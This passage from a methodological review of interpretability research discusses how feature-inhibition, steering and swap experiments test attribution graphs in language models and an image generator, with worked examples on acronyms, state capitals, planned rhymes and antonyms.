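By default, the library uses iterative patching, which lets later features take on new values. It also offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching, whose name suggests that it leaves out effects that pass through other features. A user who keeps the default is therefore not repeating Anthropic's experiment, even with the same group and the same M. Hanna and colleagues also don't specify whether an intervention freezes attention. Comparing the two sets of results requires checking both the patching method and whether attention was frozen.

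Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs for open models, lets people run interventions without writing code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) introduced a tool for selecting a supernode, setting a strength and seeing the new output. Users can also search for features that aren't in the graph and choose where to add them. In Lin's demonstration on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Texas" when "capital" was inhibited and "Albany", the capital of New York, when "Texas" was inhibited.

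### The acronym experiment

The most detailed published example of the method uses the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for which 18L gives "DAG" a probability of 99%. In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote a supernode for the word's first letter in its position in the acronym: "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G". These feed into "say DAG", partly through "say DA_".

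Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the original activation of every feature in one supernode at a time by M = −1. For each supernode, they tried several end layers and kept the one that suppressed the "DAG" logit most. They then measured the total activation of the other supernodes.

When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for each word, the features for its first letter weakened. "Say DA_" weakened when they inhibited either "Digital" or "Analytics", as it should if it combines the two letters. They chose each range for its effect on the output and then used the same range to measure the groups in between, so the changes in those groups might have been larger or smaller with another range.

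With "Group" at −1, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. "ADA" became the most likely output (85%), followed by "DAM" (4%), "DAN" (3%) and "DA" (2%). The totals for the supernodes in the diagram ranged from 0% to 105% of their original values.

"DAM" and "DAN" fit the labels because they keep the D and the A and replace only the G. "ADA" fits less well. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it contains "DA", but it has an A where the D should be, so the acronym would read "NADA". The result is strong evidence that "Group" supplies the G, but weaker evidence that the rest of the mechanism was unaffected.

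### Where the "Analytics" features have their effect

Ameisen and colleagues used the same prompt to test the prediction that inhibiting "Analytics" has less effect once the range reaches layer 13. They steered each "Analytics" feature separately, at ten times its original strength in the negative direction. They always started the range at layer 1 and varied the layer where it ended.

As predicted, the interventions worked best when the range ended before the layers that contain the acronym features.

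A range that suits "Analytics" wouldn't work for some other groups. "Say DA_", for example, has a feature in layer 15, which a range ending at layer 12 wouldn't edit. This is a good reason to choose the range separately for each supernode, but it means two bars in the same plot may come from experiments that left different parts of the model free to respond.

### Equal factors are not equal doses

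The single feature in "say _A" needed M = −5 to visibly affect the "DAG" logit, and "say DA_" had only a minor effect at M = −1. Ameisen and colleagues explain that supernodes need different strengths because their outgoing edges differ in number and size, so a small effect at M = −1 doesn't show that a group is unimportant.

The interactive graph that Ameisen and colleagues published makes it possible to estimate the difference. It lists the strongest direct inputs to one of the features in "say DA_". Adding up the listed weights for each group and multiplying by M − 1 gives the change that the graph predicts in that feature's input:

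| Group inhibited | Features listed | Combined weight | Change in input at M = −1 | M that would match "Analytics" at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Analytics" | 4 | 0.251 | −0.50 | −1 |
| "Digital" | 3 | 0.160 | −0.32 | −2.1 |
| "say D_" | 3 | 0.107 | −0.21 | −3.7 |
| "say _A" | 1 | 0.038 | −0.08 | −12.2 |

At the same factor, inhibiting "Analytics" removes more than six times as much input as inhibiting "say _A". Strengthening the inhibition of "say _A" to M = −5 brings its change to −0.23, about the same as for "say D_" at −1. This fits the finding that inhibiting "say _A" began to have an effect at −5. The figures are rough because the estimate covers only direct edges into one feature and the list shows only three of the six features in "say D_".

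If a plot shows only the effects at M = −1, the groups with the largest effects may be the ones that matter most to the model, or the researcher may have put more features in them. It would be fairer to test each group at several factors, or to report how much each intervention changed the MLP outputs.

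## Which outcomes are real tests of the graph

An outcome tests an attribution graph only if it could have contradicted the graph. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should be falsifiable and should specify what will happen under counterfactual conditions, so that the result counts for or against it. Perturbing the local replacement model fails that standard because it only repeats the arithmetic behind the graph, so the experiment has to run in the original model. Even there, constrained patching determines in advance some of the changes that researchers plot after inhibiting a supernode, and those changes would have come out the same however the original model worked.

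### Effects that have to agree with the graph

Suppose a feature s in layer 2 has an edge to a feature t in layer 6. The weight of that edge is a_s · w(s→t), where w depends on the decoder vectors of s and the encoder vector of t. An experimenter now steers s by a factor M, with layer 5 as the intervention layer:

1. At each layer from 2 to 5, the experimenter adds (M − 1) · a_s times the decoder vector of s to the recorded MLP output.
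2. These additions travel to layer 6 along the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen patterns. The graph's edge uses the same routes.
3. No MLP on the way can respond, because the experimenter has clamped them all.
4. To measure t, the experimenter takes the inner product of the new residual stream with the encoder vector of t, which is also the vector in the edge.

The pre-activation of t therefore changes by

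Δh_t = (M − 1) · a_s · w(s→t) = (M − 1) · A(s→t)

which is the graph's prediction. The experimenter has measured the same linear weights a second time. (Normalization could cause a small mismatch if the original model recomputes its denominators.)

If the encoder vector of t were replaced with random numbers, the graph would contain a meaningless edge from s to t, and the experiment would still confirm it. A match between the graph and the experiment therefore doesn't show that the original model uses t for anything. A mismatch would be a good reason to look for a bug in the code.

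Ameisen and colleagues write that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions between features. They add that confirmation is guaranteed when the intervention layer is the target feature's own layer. In the example, layer 5 is enough, because a feature in layer 6 reads the residual stream before layer 6's MLP writes to it.

### What stays open after the intervention layer

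Take a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a token. Put A in layer 2, B in layer 6 and C in layer 12, and let the intervention layer be 5. B has an activation of 10, of which 4 comes from A. C also has an activation of 10, of which 5 comes from B and nothing comes directly from A. (The numbers are invented.)

The experimenter inhibits A with M = −1. B necessarily falls by 8, to 2. According to the graph, B's contribution to C should then fall in proportion, from 5 to 1, so C should fall from 10 to 6 and the token's logit should fall too. This prediction could fail, because the original model's MLPs take over from layer 6 and may not treat the altered residual stream as the transcoder does. If C stays at 10 or rises to 13, the graph has failed the test.

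The same experiment tests less if the intervention layer is later:

| Intervention layer | B (layer 6) | C (layer 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Must fall | Free to respond to the fall in B |
| 8 | Must fall | Can respond only to what B changes after layer 8 |
| 11 | Must fall | Can't respond to B at all |

With the intervention layer at 11, C stays at 10 even if the chain is real, because every MLP output through which B could affect C is clamped at a value calculated beforehand. An unchanged C would therefore not be evidence against the chain. The best intervention layer is the one just before B's own, because B is still certain to fall but the effects of that fall are not fixed in advance.

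Lindsey and colleagues note that features after the intervention layer can depart from the graph when mechanisms it missed overwhelm a direct effect it got right. For example, A might really supply 1 unit to C, but inhibiting A could also cause a change elsewhere that pushes C up by 3. Ameisen and colleagues mention that components that were initially inactive may correct for the perturbation and dampen it.

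The other possibility is that the knock-on effect doesn't exist in the original model. A transcoder learns to reproduce outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. So the graph may contain a step from B to C that doesn't occur in the model.

The graph can also leave out a step that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny hand-built model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The model's first layer works out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer combines the two results. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. Their longer write-up reports that the CLT reconstructed the model perfectly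 with no active features in the second layer. Features in the first layer wrote the final answer directly, which turned the real chain A→B→C into two separate effects, A→B and A→C. The researchers attribute this to the training penalty, which increases much less when an active feature gets another decoder vector than when a second feature activates.

Inhibiting A wouldn't expose this error, since C depends on A in both the CLT and the original model. Blocking the first layer's output from reaching the second layer would. If the CLT were right, the model would still produce the final answer, but the researchers confirmed that it doesn't. Their evidence from real language models is only indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in those models.

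### Testing a knock-on effect against a direct one

A group can also change the output directly, bypassing the intermediate features in the graph, if its decoder vectors happen to point toward the right token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested for this in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version continues with "an", the correct article if the next word is "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" feed features that promote "an".

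They set such planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing the features hurt performance on sentences that needed "an", and multiplying them improved it drastically. They then repeated both interventions while freezing all the other features, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Zeroing now did less harm, and multiplying hurt as often as it helped. Much of the planning features' effect must therefore pass through other features.

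This is about as direct a test of a downstream effect as the method allows, and the result could easily have gone the other way. In the control, zeroing randomly chosen active features also occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying random features didn't improve it. Correcting a wrong answer is therefore more convincing evidence than breaking a right one, since it is easy to damage a model.

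Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is active in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but the indirect effect through the sum and output features was strong enough to change the prediction.

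### Ranking the evidence

Guaranteed effects are the weakest test of the graph, even though they are often the largest changes in a plot, because they would look the same if the graph were wrong.

Knock-on effects on other supernodes are real evidence, because the original model has to produce them. But a strong inhibition can disturb many things at once. If supernode C weakens after an experimenter inhibits supernode A with a large negative factor, the chain from A to C may be real, or the inhibition may have weakened most features.

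If an intervention lowers the activation of group C but not of group D, general damage to the model is a poor explanation for the drop. In the Michael Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group. This fits a graph in which the two groups affect the logit along parallel paths.

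But D only tests the graph if the intervention could have changed it. An intervention can't change groups in earlier layers, because the computation runs forward, or groups at earlier token positions. When Lindsey and colleagues edited the "antonym" features in a prompt about the opposite of "small", the upstream groups didn't change, but this isn't evidence for the graph. An intervention also can't change a group inside the clamped range if that group has no edge from the inhibited group.

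Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. Outputs are easy to interpret, and measuring them doesn't involve the transcoder's encoders. Outputs can also change in more ways than a group's activation, which can only go up, go down or stay the same. The model can replace "Austin" with any of tens of thousands of tokens, so a replacement that fits the labels is much less likely to happen by chance than a fall in the "Austin" logit.

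Some groups, such as "say Austin", write almost directly to the logit of a particular token. Inhibiting "say Austin" subtracts a vector that points toward "Austin", so "Austin" is almost guaranteed to become less likely, though later MLPs could in principle undo the change. The output is the best evidence about the graph when the group is several steps away from the output, or when the experimenter has separated direct from indirect effects, as Hanna and Ameisen did.

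### Picking the layer with the largest effect

The usual practice of Ameisen and colleagues, keeping whichever intervention layer has the largest effect, makes the test easier to pass.

Trying several layer ranges raises the chance of a false positive. The model 18L has 17 MLP layers, so a range can end in up to 17 places. Suppose a group with no real role in the answer has a 5% chance of producing an impressive drop in the logit at any one of them. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one impressive drop would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

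Selecting the layer this way also weakens the test of whether the logit moves in the predicted direction. If the graph predicts a fall, and the logit rises at 12 layers and falls at 5 others, the experimenter reports a fall. The graph fails this test only if the logit holds steady or rises at every layer tried.

In the acronym experiment, the word that replaced "DAG" and which other groups stayed unchanged are better evidence than how far the logit fell. All of these outcomes come from the same run, but nobody chose the layer to get a particular replacement word or to keep particular groups unchanged.

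*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the general problem that single estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. It proposes adding uncertainty bounds that stay valid however long the researcher keeps looking. There are simpler remedies for the choice of layer. An experimenter can publish the results for every layer, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the "Analytics" features, where the graph predicted the shape of the whole curve. Or the experimenter can choose the range of layers for a stated reason other than effect size, as Hanna and colleagues did for their "Texas" group.

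### What the researchers fixed in advance

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which matters most for selective outcomes. Otherwise, researchers could find that two of the six features in a group barely respond, move them elsewhere, and report a clean result. They could also see the model answer "Sacramento" and rename the inhibited group to match.

The layer, the steering factor, and the standard for success remain open. In the Dallas experiment, for example, Lindsey and colleagues don't state how large a change still counts as "largely unaffected". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, because a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. For a supernode, the threshold might be that the target group falls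 below 50% while the spared group stays above 90%.

Blinding also helps when judging outputs involves discretion. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, a model that generates images. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which, and answered one question by choosing from a fixed list of labels. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, whose agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 to 0.80 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Language-model experiments rarely need annotators to judge a one-word answer such as "Sacramento", but blinding would be valuable where the output is a sentence or a symptom.

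### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first working out the state, or by using a shortcut, such as a link memorized from similar sentences in the training data.

Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" but not "say a capital", and inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" but not "Texas". Both lowered "say Austin". The fall in "Texas" is the weakest part of this result. The graph has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Texas", so the fall may have been guaranteed, depending on where the "Texas" features lie relative to the intervention layer. The fall in "say Austin" is more interesting because the main route from "Dallas" to "say Austin" runs through "Texas". But inhibiting "Dallas" could have lowered "say Austin" a little through the direct edges to "Austin" features, even if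 "Texas" played no part.

Both groups that stayed largely unchanged could have changed. "Capital" comes before "Dallas" in the prompt, so the model could have used it to work out the state. The "say a capital" features promote the next word, so "Dallas" could have affected them.

The two experiments are stronger evidence together than separately. If Lindsey and colleagues had only inhibited "Dallas", they could not have ruled out that "say a capital" is simply hard to change. The second experiment shows that it changes readily when the right group does. Similarly, the first experiment shows that "Texas" can fall, so its stability in the second is informative. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

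The strongest evidence comes from the model's outputs. It produced other state capitals when "Dallas" was inhibited, and completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited. General damage to the model might have produced a common word such as "the" in both cases, but it is hard to see why it would leave the model still producing capitals in only the first.

The outputs don't show whether the model goes through "Texas". If it had memorized that "capital" and "Dallas" together call for "Austin", then without "Dallas" it would still have reason to name a capital, most naturally another state's. So this result supports separate roles for "Dallas" and "capital" more than it supports the intermediate step. Replacing "Texas" with another state gives better evidence for that step. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate at the same time.

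### The preeclampsia experiment

In another prompt, Lindsey and colleagues described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's two most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

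The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but in the graph, features for pregnancy and blood pressure strongly excite a group of preeclampsia features, which excite features for further symptoms of the condition. A weaker path leads to a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia group, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became "decreased appetite". They point out that this is a common symptom of gallbladder disease, the rival diagnosis in the graph.

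The symptom features are one step from the inhibited group, so their drop in activation may again have been guaranteed, but the new answer was not. The model could have kept "visual disturbances", since headache and high blood pressure suggest it even without a diagnosis, or it could have produced something that wasn't a symptom at all. It gave a sensible medical answer, so the inhibition removed the original diagnosis without destroying the model's ability to do the task.

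The link between "decreased appetite" and the rival diagnosis is less secure. Loss of appetite accompanies many illnesses, and a doctor might ask about it for almost any patient with nausea and abdominal pain. The graph made some gallbladder symptom a plausible replacement, but it didn't point specifically to this one. The Dallas result is a more demanding test because "another state capital" is a narrower category than "a symptom that fits gallbladder disease". A good follow-up would be to inhibit the gallbladder features as well. The explanation would look much stronger if "decreased appetite" then disappeared.

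### Necessary, or only involved

A group can take part in a mechanism without being necessary for the result, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the group doesn't matter.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) recounts how David Lewis first defined causal dependence counterfactually. E depends on C if E would have happened with C and wouldn't have without it. Lewis later noted that this dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and extended the account to chains of causes. The standard problem case is a cause with a backup, where the effect would have happened even without the cause.

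Language models have many backup mechanisms, so ablating one that contributes to an answer may not change the answer. Suppose "Austin" has a logit 6 higher than the next most likely token. The route through "Texas" and a memorized shortcut each contribute 4 to that lead, and other features subtract 2. Ablating either route alone reduces the lead to 2, and the model still answers "Austin". Ablating both reduces it to −2, and the answer changes. Neither route is necessary, but both contribute, and an experimenter who ablated them one at a time and looked only at the top answer would miss both. Ameisen and colleagues report often seeing mechanisms cooperate in parallel like this, so they consider necessity too restrictive a standard.

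Negative steering can change the answer even when the model doesn't need the route. If the experimenter sets the "Texas" route to M = −1, the lead of "Austin" falls by 8, to −2, and the answer changes, whereas setting it to zero would have left "Austin" on top. Most of the published inhibition experiments use negative factors, so a changed answer in them is evidence that the route influences the answer. Showing that the model needs the route would require a separate ablation at M = 0.

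Hanna and Ameisen report a case in which ablation has little effect on the answer. The Qwen-3 models had about as many planning features active on sentences that needed "a" as on those that needed "an", but zeroing these features barely changed their answers on the "a" sentences. The models default to "a", so they get these sentences right even without a plan.

A feature can be necessary without being interesting. In an addition prompt, features that only mark the prompt as a math problem may be essential to getting any number out of the model. Ameisen and colleagues call such features "boring" but necessary, and often leave them out of their diagrams. Inhibiting one could completely ruin the answer but reveal nothing about how the model adds.

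## Amplifying a group and swapping one group for another

Inhibiting "Texas" can show that the answer "Austin" depends on those features, but not that the rest of the circuit would also work with another state in their place. To test that, an experimenter can inhibit "Texas", activate "California", and see whether the model answers "Sacramento".

Amplifying a group tests whether it is enough to produce an effect, given everything else active on the prompt. A swap inhibits one group while activating another, to test whether later features use the group as a variable, in this case "which state".

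The new group is usually inactive on the original prompt, so the experimenter takes its activations from a second prompt where it is active. Call those activations a′_s, and let k be the multiple of them that the experimenter injects. The graph's arithmetic then gives a downstream feature t the pre-activation

h_new = h + (M − 1) · E + k · Σ_s a′_s · w(s→t)

The middle term comes from inhibiting the old group, and the last term comes from injecting the new group. If the experimenter freezes attention, w depends on the attention patterns of the original prompt, so the second prompt's graph only roughly predicts the size of the effect.

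Suppose, using invented numbers, that "say Sacramento" has a threshold of 7 and gets 2 from "say a capital" on the Dallas prompt, so it is inactive. Injecting "California" at its natural strength (k = 1) adds 6, which brings the total to 8 and activates the feature. Without "say a capital", the total would be 6 and the feature would stay inactive. "California" is therefore enough to activate "say Sacramento" here only because the prompt also activates "say a capital".

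### When an injection bypasses the circuit

The main objection to these experiments is that a strong injection may push the output directly, without using the path in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that "Texas" features raise the "Austin" logit through "say Austin" and also through direct edges to the output. "California" features presumably do the same for "Sacramento", so a strong enough injection could change the answer through the direct edges alone.

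The risk is clear when one group of features has two effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the "4 + 5" features push the model to output 9, but they also supply the 9 that later features need for the multiplication. An experimenter who amplified them and got the answer "9" would learn nothing about how the model multiplies.

One control is to vary the strength of the injection. Suppose that "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 2 logits after the experimenter inhibits "Texas", and that injecting "California" at its natural strength adds 3 logits to "Sacramento" through "say Sacramento" and 0.5 directly. The answer should then change at about 0.6 times the natural strength (2 / 3.5). If the path through "say Sacramento" doesn't exist, the answer should change at 4 times the natural strength (2 / 0.5). A change at or below natural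 strength is therefore good evidence for the path. A change that requires a much higher strength is ambiguous, because the path may not exist or the transcoder may capture only part of it.

The experimenter can also inject the same features at another token position, where they have no role in the graph, or measure the groups between the injection and the output. If the path is real, these groups should respond, and freezing them should remove most of the effect on the output. Their response is informative only if the patching method didn't guarantee it.

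### Making the model answer when it doesn't know

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognize the name and normally replies that it can't find a record of him. In the graphs, "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features that promote this reply. Amplifying the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

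The amplified features are unlikely to have selected chess by directly raising its logit, because they are active for many kinds of familiar subject and are not specific to chess. More likely, the amplification removed a block, and the features for naming a sport, which were already active, then determined the output. The amplification could still have directly lowered the logit for the first word of the apology.

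A similar experiment had better controls. Asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, Haiku said it couldn't. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and the model made up a paper. The effect grew as they raised the activation. Amplification doesn't always work in the other direction, however, because activating "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Michael Jordan.

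### Replacing "Texas" with "California"

To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt about capitals. The new graph had the same layout, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they then inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

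This is more specific than the result of inhibiting "Dallas", which made the model name other state capitals. Here the experimenters chose the capital in advance, and damage alone would not favor that one. The swap also shows, as the inhibition experiments did not, that the model can get from a state to its capital on this prompt, because a memorized link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" can't produce "Sacramento".

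It is harder to rule out that the "California" features raised the logit of "Sacramento" directly. But these features probably raise the logits of many Californian places, and Los Angeles and San Francisco appear in text far more often than Sacramento. The output "Sacramento" therefore suggests that the "say a capital" features were still contributing. An experimenter could test this by inhibiting those features during the swap. If the circuit works as drawn, the model should then name something else in California.

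Lindsey and colleagues made several other swaps of this kind. Some needed a larger injection to change the answer, and in those cases the new features didn't represent a US state. The researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. Alternatively, the circuit may hardly respond to them, and more of the effect may come through the direct edges. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the injection.

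The intermediate group doesn't seem specific to the Dallas prompt. Patel and colleagues' automated pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Researchers could therefore try swaps on many such prompts, but this result doesn't show that the swaps would work.

### Antonyms and synonyms in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts share supernodes containing 27 features. Of these, 20 are active in all three languages, although only 10 survive pruning in all three graphs. The researchers divided the task into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language, and tried to change each part separately.

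To change the operation, they inhibited the antonym features at the last token and injected synonym features from the same depth of the model. They had found both groups using English prompts, but the swap produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. A direct push toward an English word such as "little" can't explain a Chinese answer, so the features for the output language must still have determined which language the model answered in.

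However, the injection had to be unnaturally strong. The experiment injected the synonym features at 6 times their activation on the synonym prompt. The answer changed at about 4 times that activation, with little difference between languages. By the dose argument, a crossover this high is a reason for caution.

Attention heads may explain why the swap needed a larger dose. Lindsey and colleagues think the antonym features affect the "large" features mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which their graphs can't show. If they also froze attention during the swap, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their standard procedure, the synonym features could act only through weaker routes. Those features would then need a larger dose even if the researchers had identified the right groups.

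Injecting the synonym features probably doesn't amount to subtracting the antonym features a second time. If the two groups were opposites, their decoder vectors would have strongly negative inner products, but the lowest is only slightly negative.

To change the operand, the researchers intervened at the token for "small" in each language. Many features there respond only to the word itself, so the researchers selected the ones with the most influence in the graph, which represent size. They replaced these with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot", and the model gave an antonym of "hot" in the right language. To change the output language, they replaced early features that detect the language of the prompt, and the model gave the same answer in another language.

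These three results are more convincing together. Each swap changed one part of the answer and left the other two in place, as expected if the circuit uses the groups as separate variables. If the injections only pushed the model strongly toward particular words, it would be surprising for all three to leave the rest of the answer intact.

### Changing the year in a citation

Lindsey and colleagues tested a swap on the *Polymer* citation, where the model adds 36 to 1959 to get 1995. They replaced the "_6 + _9" feature, for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, with a "_9 + _9" feature. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should then end in 8, and the model's output changed from 1995 to 1998.

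A random final digit would match such a prediction one time in ten, so a single example is only moderate evidence. The swap still has an advantage over the inhibition experiments on "36+59=" because it specifies the wrong answer in advance, whereas the graph couldn't predict which wrong digit inhibition would produce.

The first three digits stayed the same, so the features for the approximate size of the year seem to have been unaffected. It is unclear whether the "_9 + _9" feature acted through features for a sum ending in 8 or changed the last digit directly. The first explanation is more likely because suppressing the original feature had worked mostly through later features.

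### Planned rhymes

The best-known swap concerns a rhyming couplet. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated them, and they in turn promoted the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to pick the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

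To test whether the plan takes effect at the newline, the researchers inhibited the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

This is a strong control for the possibility that the "green" feature merely raises the logit for "green". If it did, injecting the feature just before the final word should work at least as well as injecting it several words earlier. The later injection had no effect, so the model must be carrying information from the newline to the end of the line.

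The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole second line, sampling 500 lines per experiment. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as its end. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote a group of features for comparisons. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model produced wording that led to "habit".

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This happened even when the word broke the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote a line ending in "verdant green". One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the features represent the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

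The 70% figure measures how often an injected plan works, not how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

### Planning in open models

Later work divides the claim into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an early representation causes a particular word or rhyme to appear later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word or rhyme. The injections into 25 poems mainly test forward planning, because a line can end in "green" even if the earlier words don't lead up to it.

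The original couplet doesn't produce the same result in every model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They used features from sparse autoencoders and set two conditions for planning. First, a feature had to promote a word that appeared later in the output. Second, inhibiting that feature at an earlier position had to change the next token, change at least one word before the later word, and remove the later word.

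No feature in the couplet met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised. To save computation, the researchers inhibited features in clusters, which averaged about 50 features each. The features in a cluster shared a layer and position and promoted the same later word. The researchers excluded results where the steering produced nonsense, since a broken output would satisfy the second condition even if the model had no plan.

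On simple programming problems, the same model sometimes did plan. For one problem, it normally wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for the "2" before the model opened the first bracket, it began a recursive function instead and never wrote the "2".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested rhyming in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the model's activations at the end of lines rhyming with each word, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added the result at a single token. This is also a swap, but it uses whole activation patterns instead of labelled features.

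The swap worked in every model when applied at the last word of the first line. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in the weakest models. Swapping at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, so most of these models don't hold the rhyme at the newline, the position that mattered in Haiku.

In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the route the injection takes. After a first line ending in "brick", the model normally continued the second line with "every trick", but under steering it continued with "sun and rain". Steering raised the logit difference in favor of the new continuation from −2.6 to 5.48. They then removed the steering but set the outputs of two attention heads to their values under steering. This raised the difference from −2.6 to 4.61, recovering 89% of the steering effect. In three other couplets, the same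 two heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. Both heads read from the last word of the first line and the newline, so most of the effect follows a route consistent with a planned rhyme.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, leaving only the rest of the second line as a clue to the rhyme. They then had the model supply the final word again. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models recovered the new rhyme at close to the normal rate, so the swap had also changed the words before the last one.

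Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the rhyme features by −3 and injected those from another couplet at 7 times their original activation. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming. But with the steering still on, they produced it equally often after the original wording and after the new wording, so the rewritten lines didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

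The two tests may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could retrieve the injected rhyme from it whatever the second line contained. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number, which may have left part of the old rhyme in place. Forward planning therefore looks fairly general among these models, but the evidence for backward planning depends on the model and the test.

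Hanna and Ameisen did see some backward planning over shorter distances. In ordinary stories, they amplified features that promote a particular word before it appears. The models, especially the larger ones, sometimes wrote a whole phrase, such as "in the night", to accommodate the word. Few outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted to it, and the result was sensitive to the steering strength.

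### Concept and context in an image generator

Mazur and colleagues applied similar interventions to the image generator FLUX.1, where a single picture can show several effects. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", they compared five concept features, which are active on the words "baseball bat", with five context features, which are active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". They found the context features by following the graph back from a concept feature.

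They took both groups from this one graph and inhibited them on 16 prompts, with three images per prompt and a steering factor of −15. Blinded annotators labelled the images. Inhibiting the context features left the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of images, typically turning the bat into a plain wooden stick. Inhibiting the concept features did this in 27.1% of images and replaced or removed the object in 45.8%, compared with 6.3% for the context features. When both groups were inhibited, 2.1% of images still showed a recognizable object.

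These different effects are good evidence that the two groups have different roles, because general damage to the image would look much the same whichever group caused it. A method that selects features by their activity on the words "baseball bat" would have missed the context group.

The prompt "a bat" normally produces images of the animal. When Mazur and colleagues multiplied the baseball context features by 30, 33% of images showed the baseball meaning, and when they multiplied them by 100, 70% did. Because these factors are so large, the experiment is better evidence that the features can change the meaning than of what they do at normal strength.

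Timing served as a control here, much as token position did in the poem. FLUX.1 built each image in four steps, and the graphs showed that the text mattered mostly in the early steps. Inhibiting the features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.
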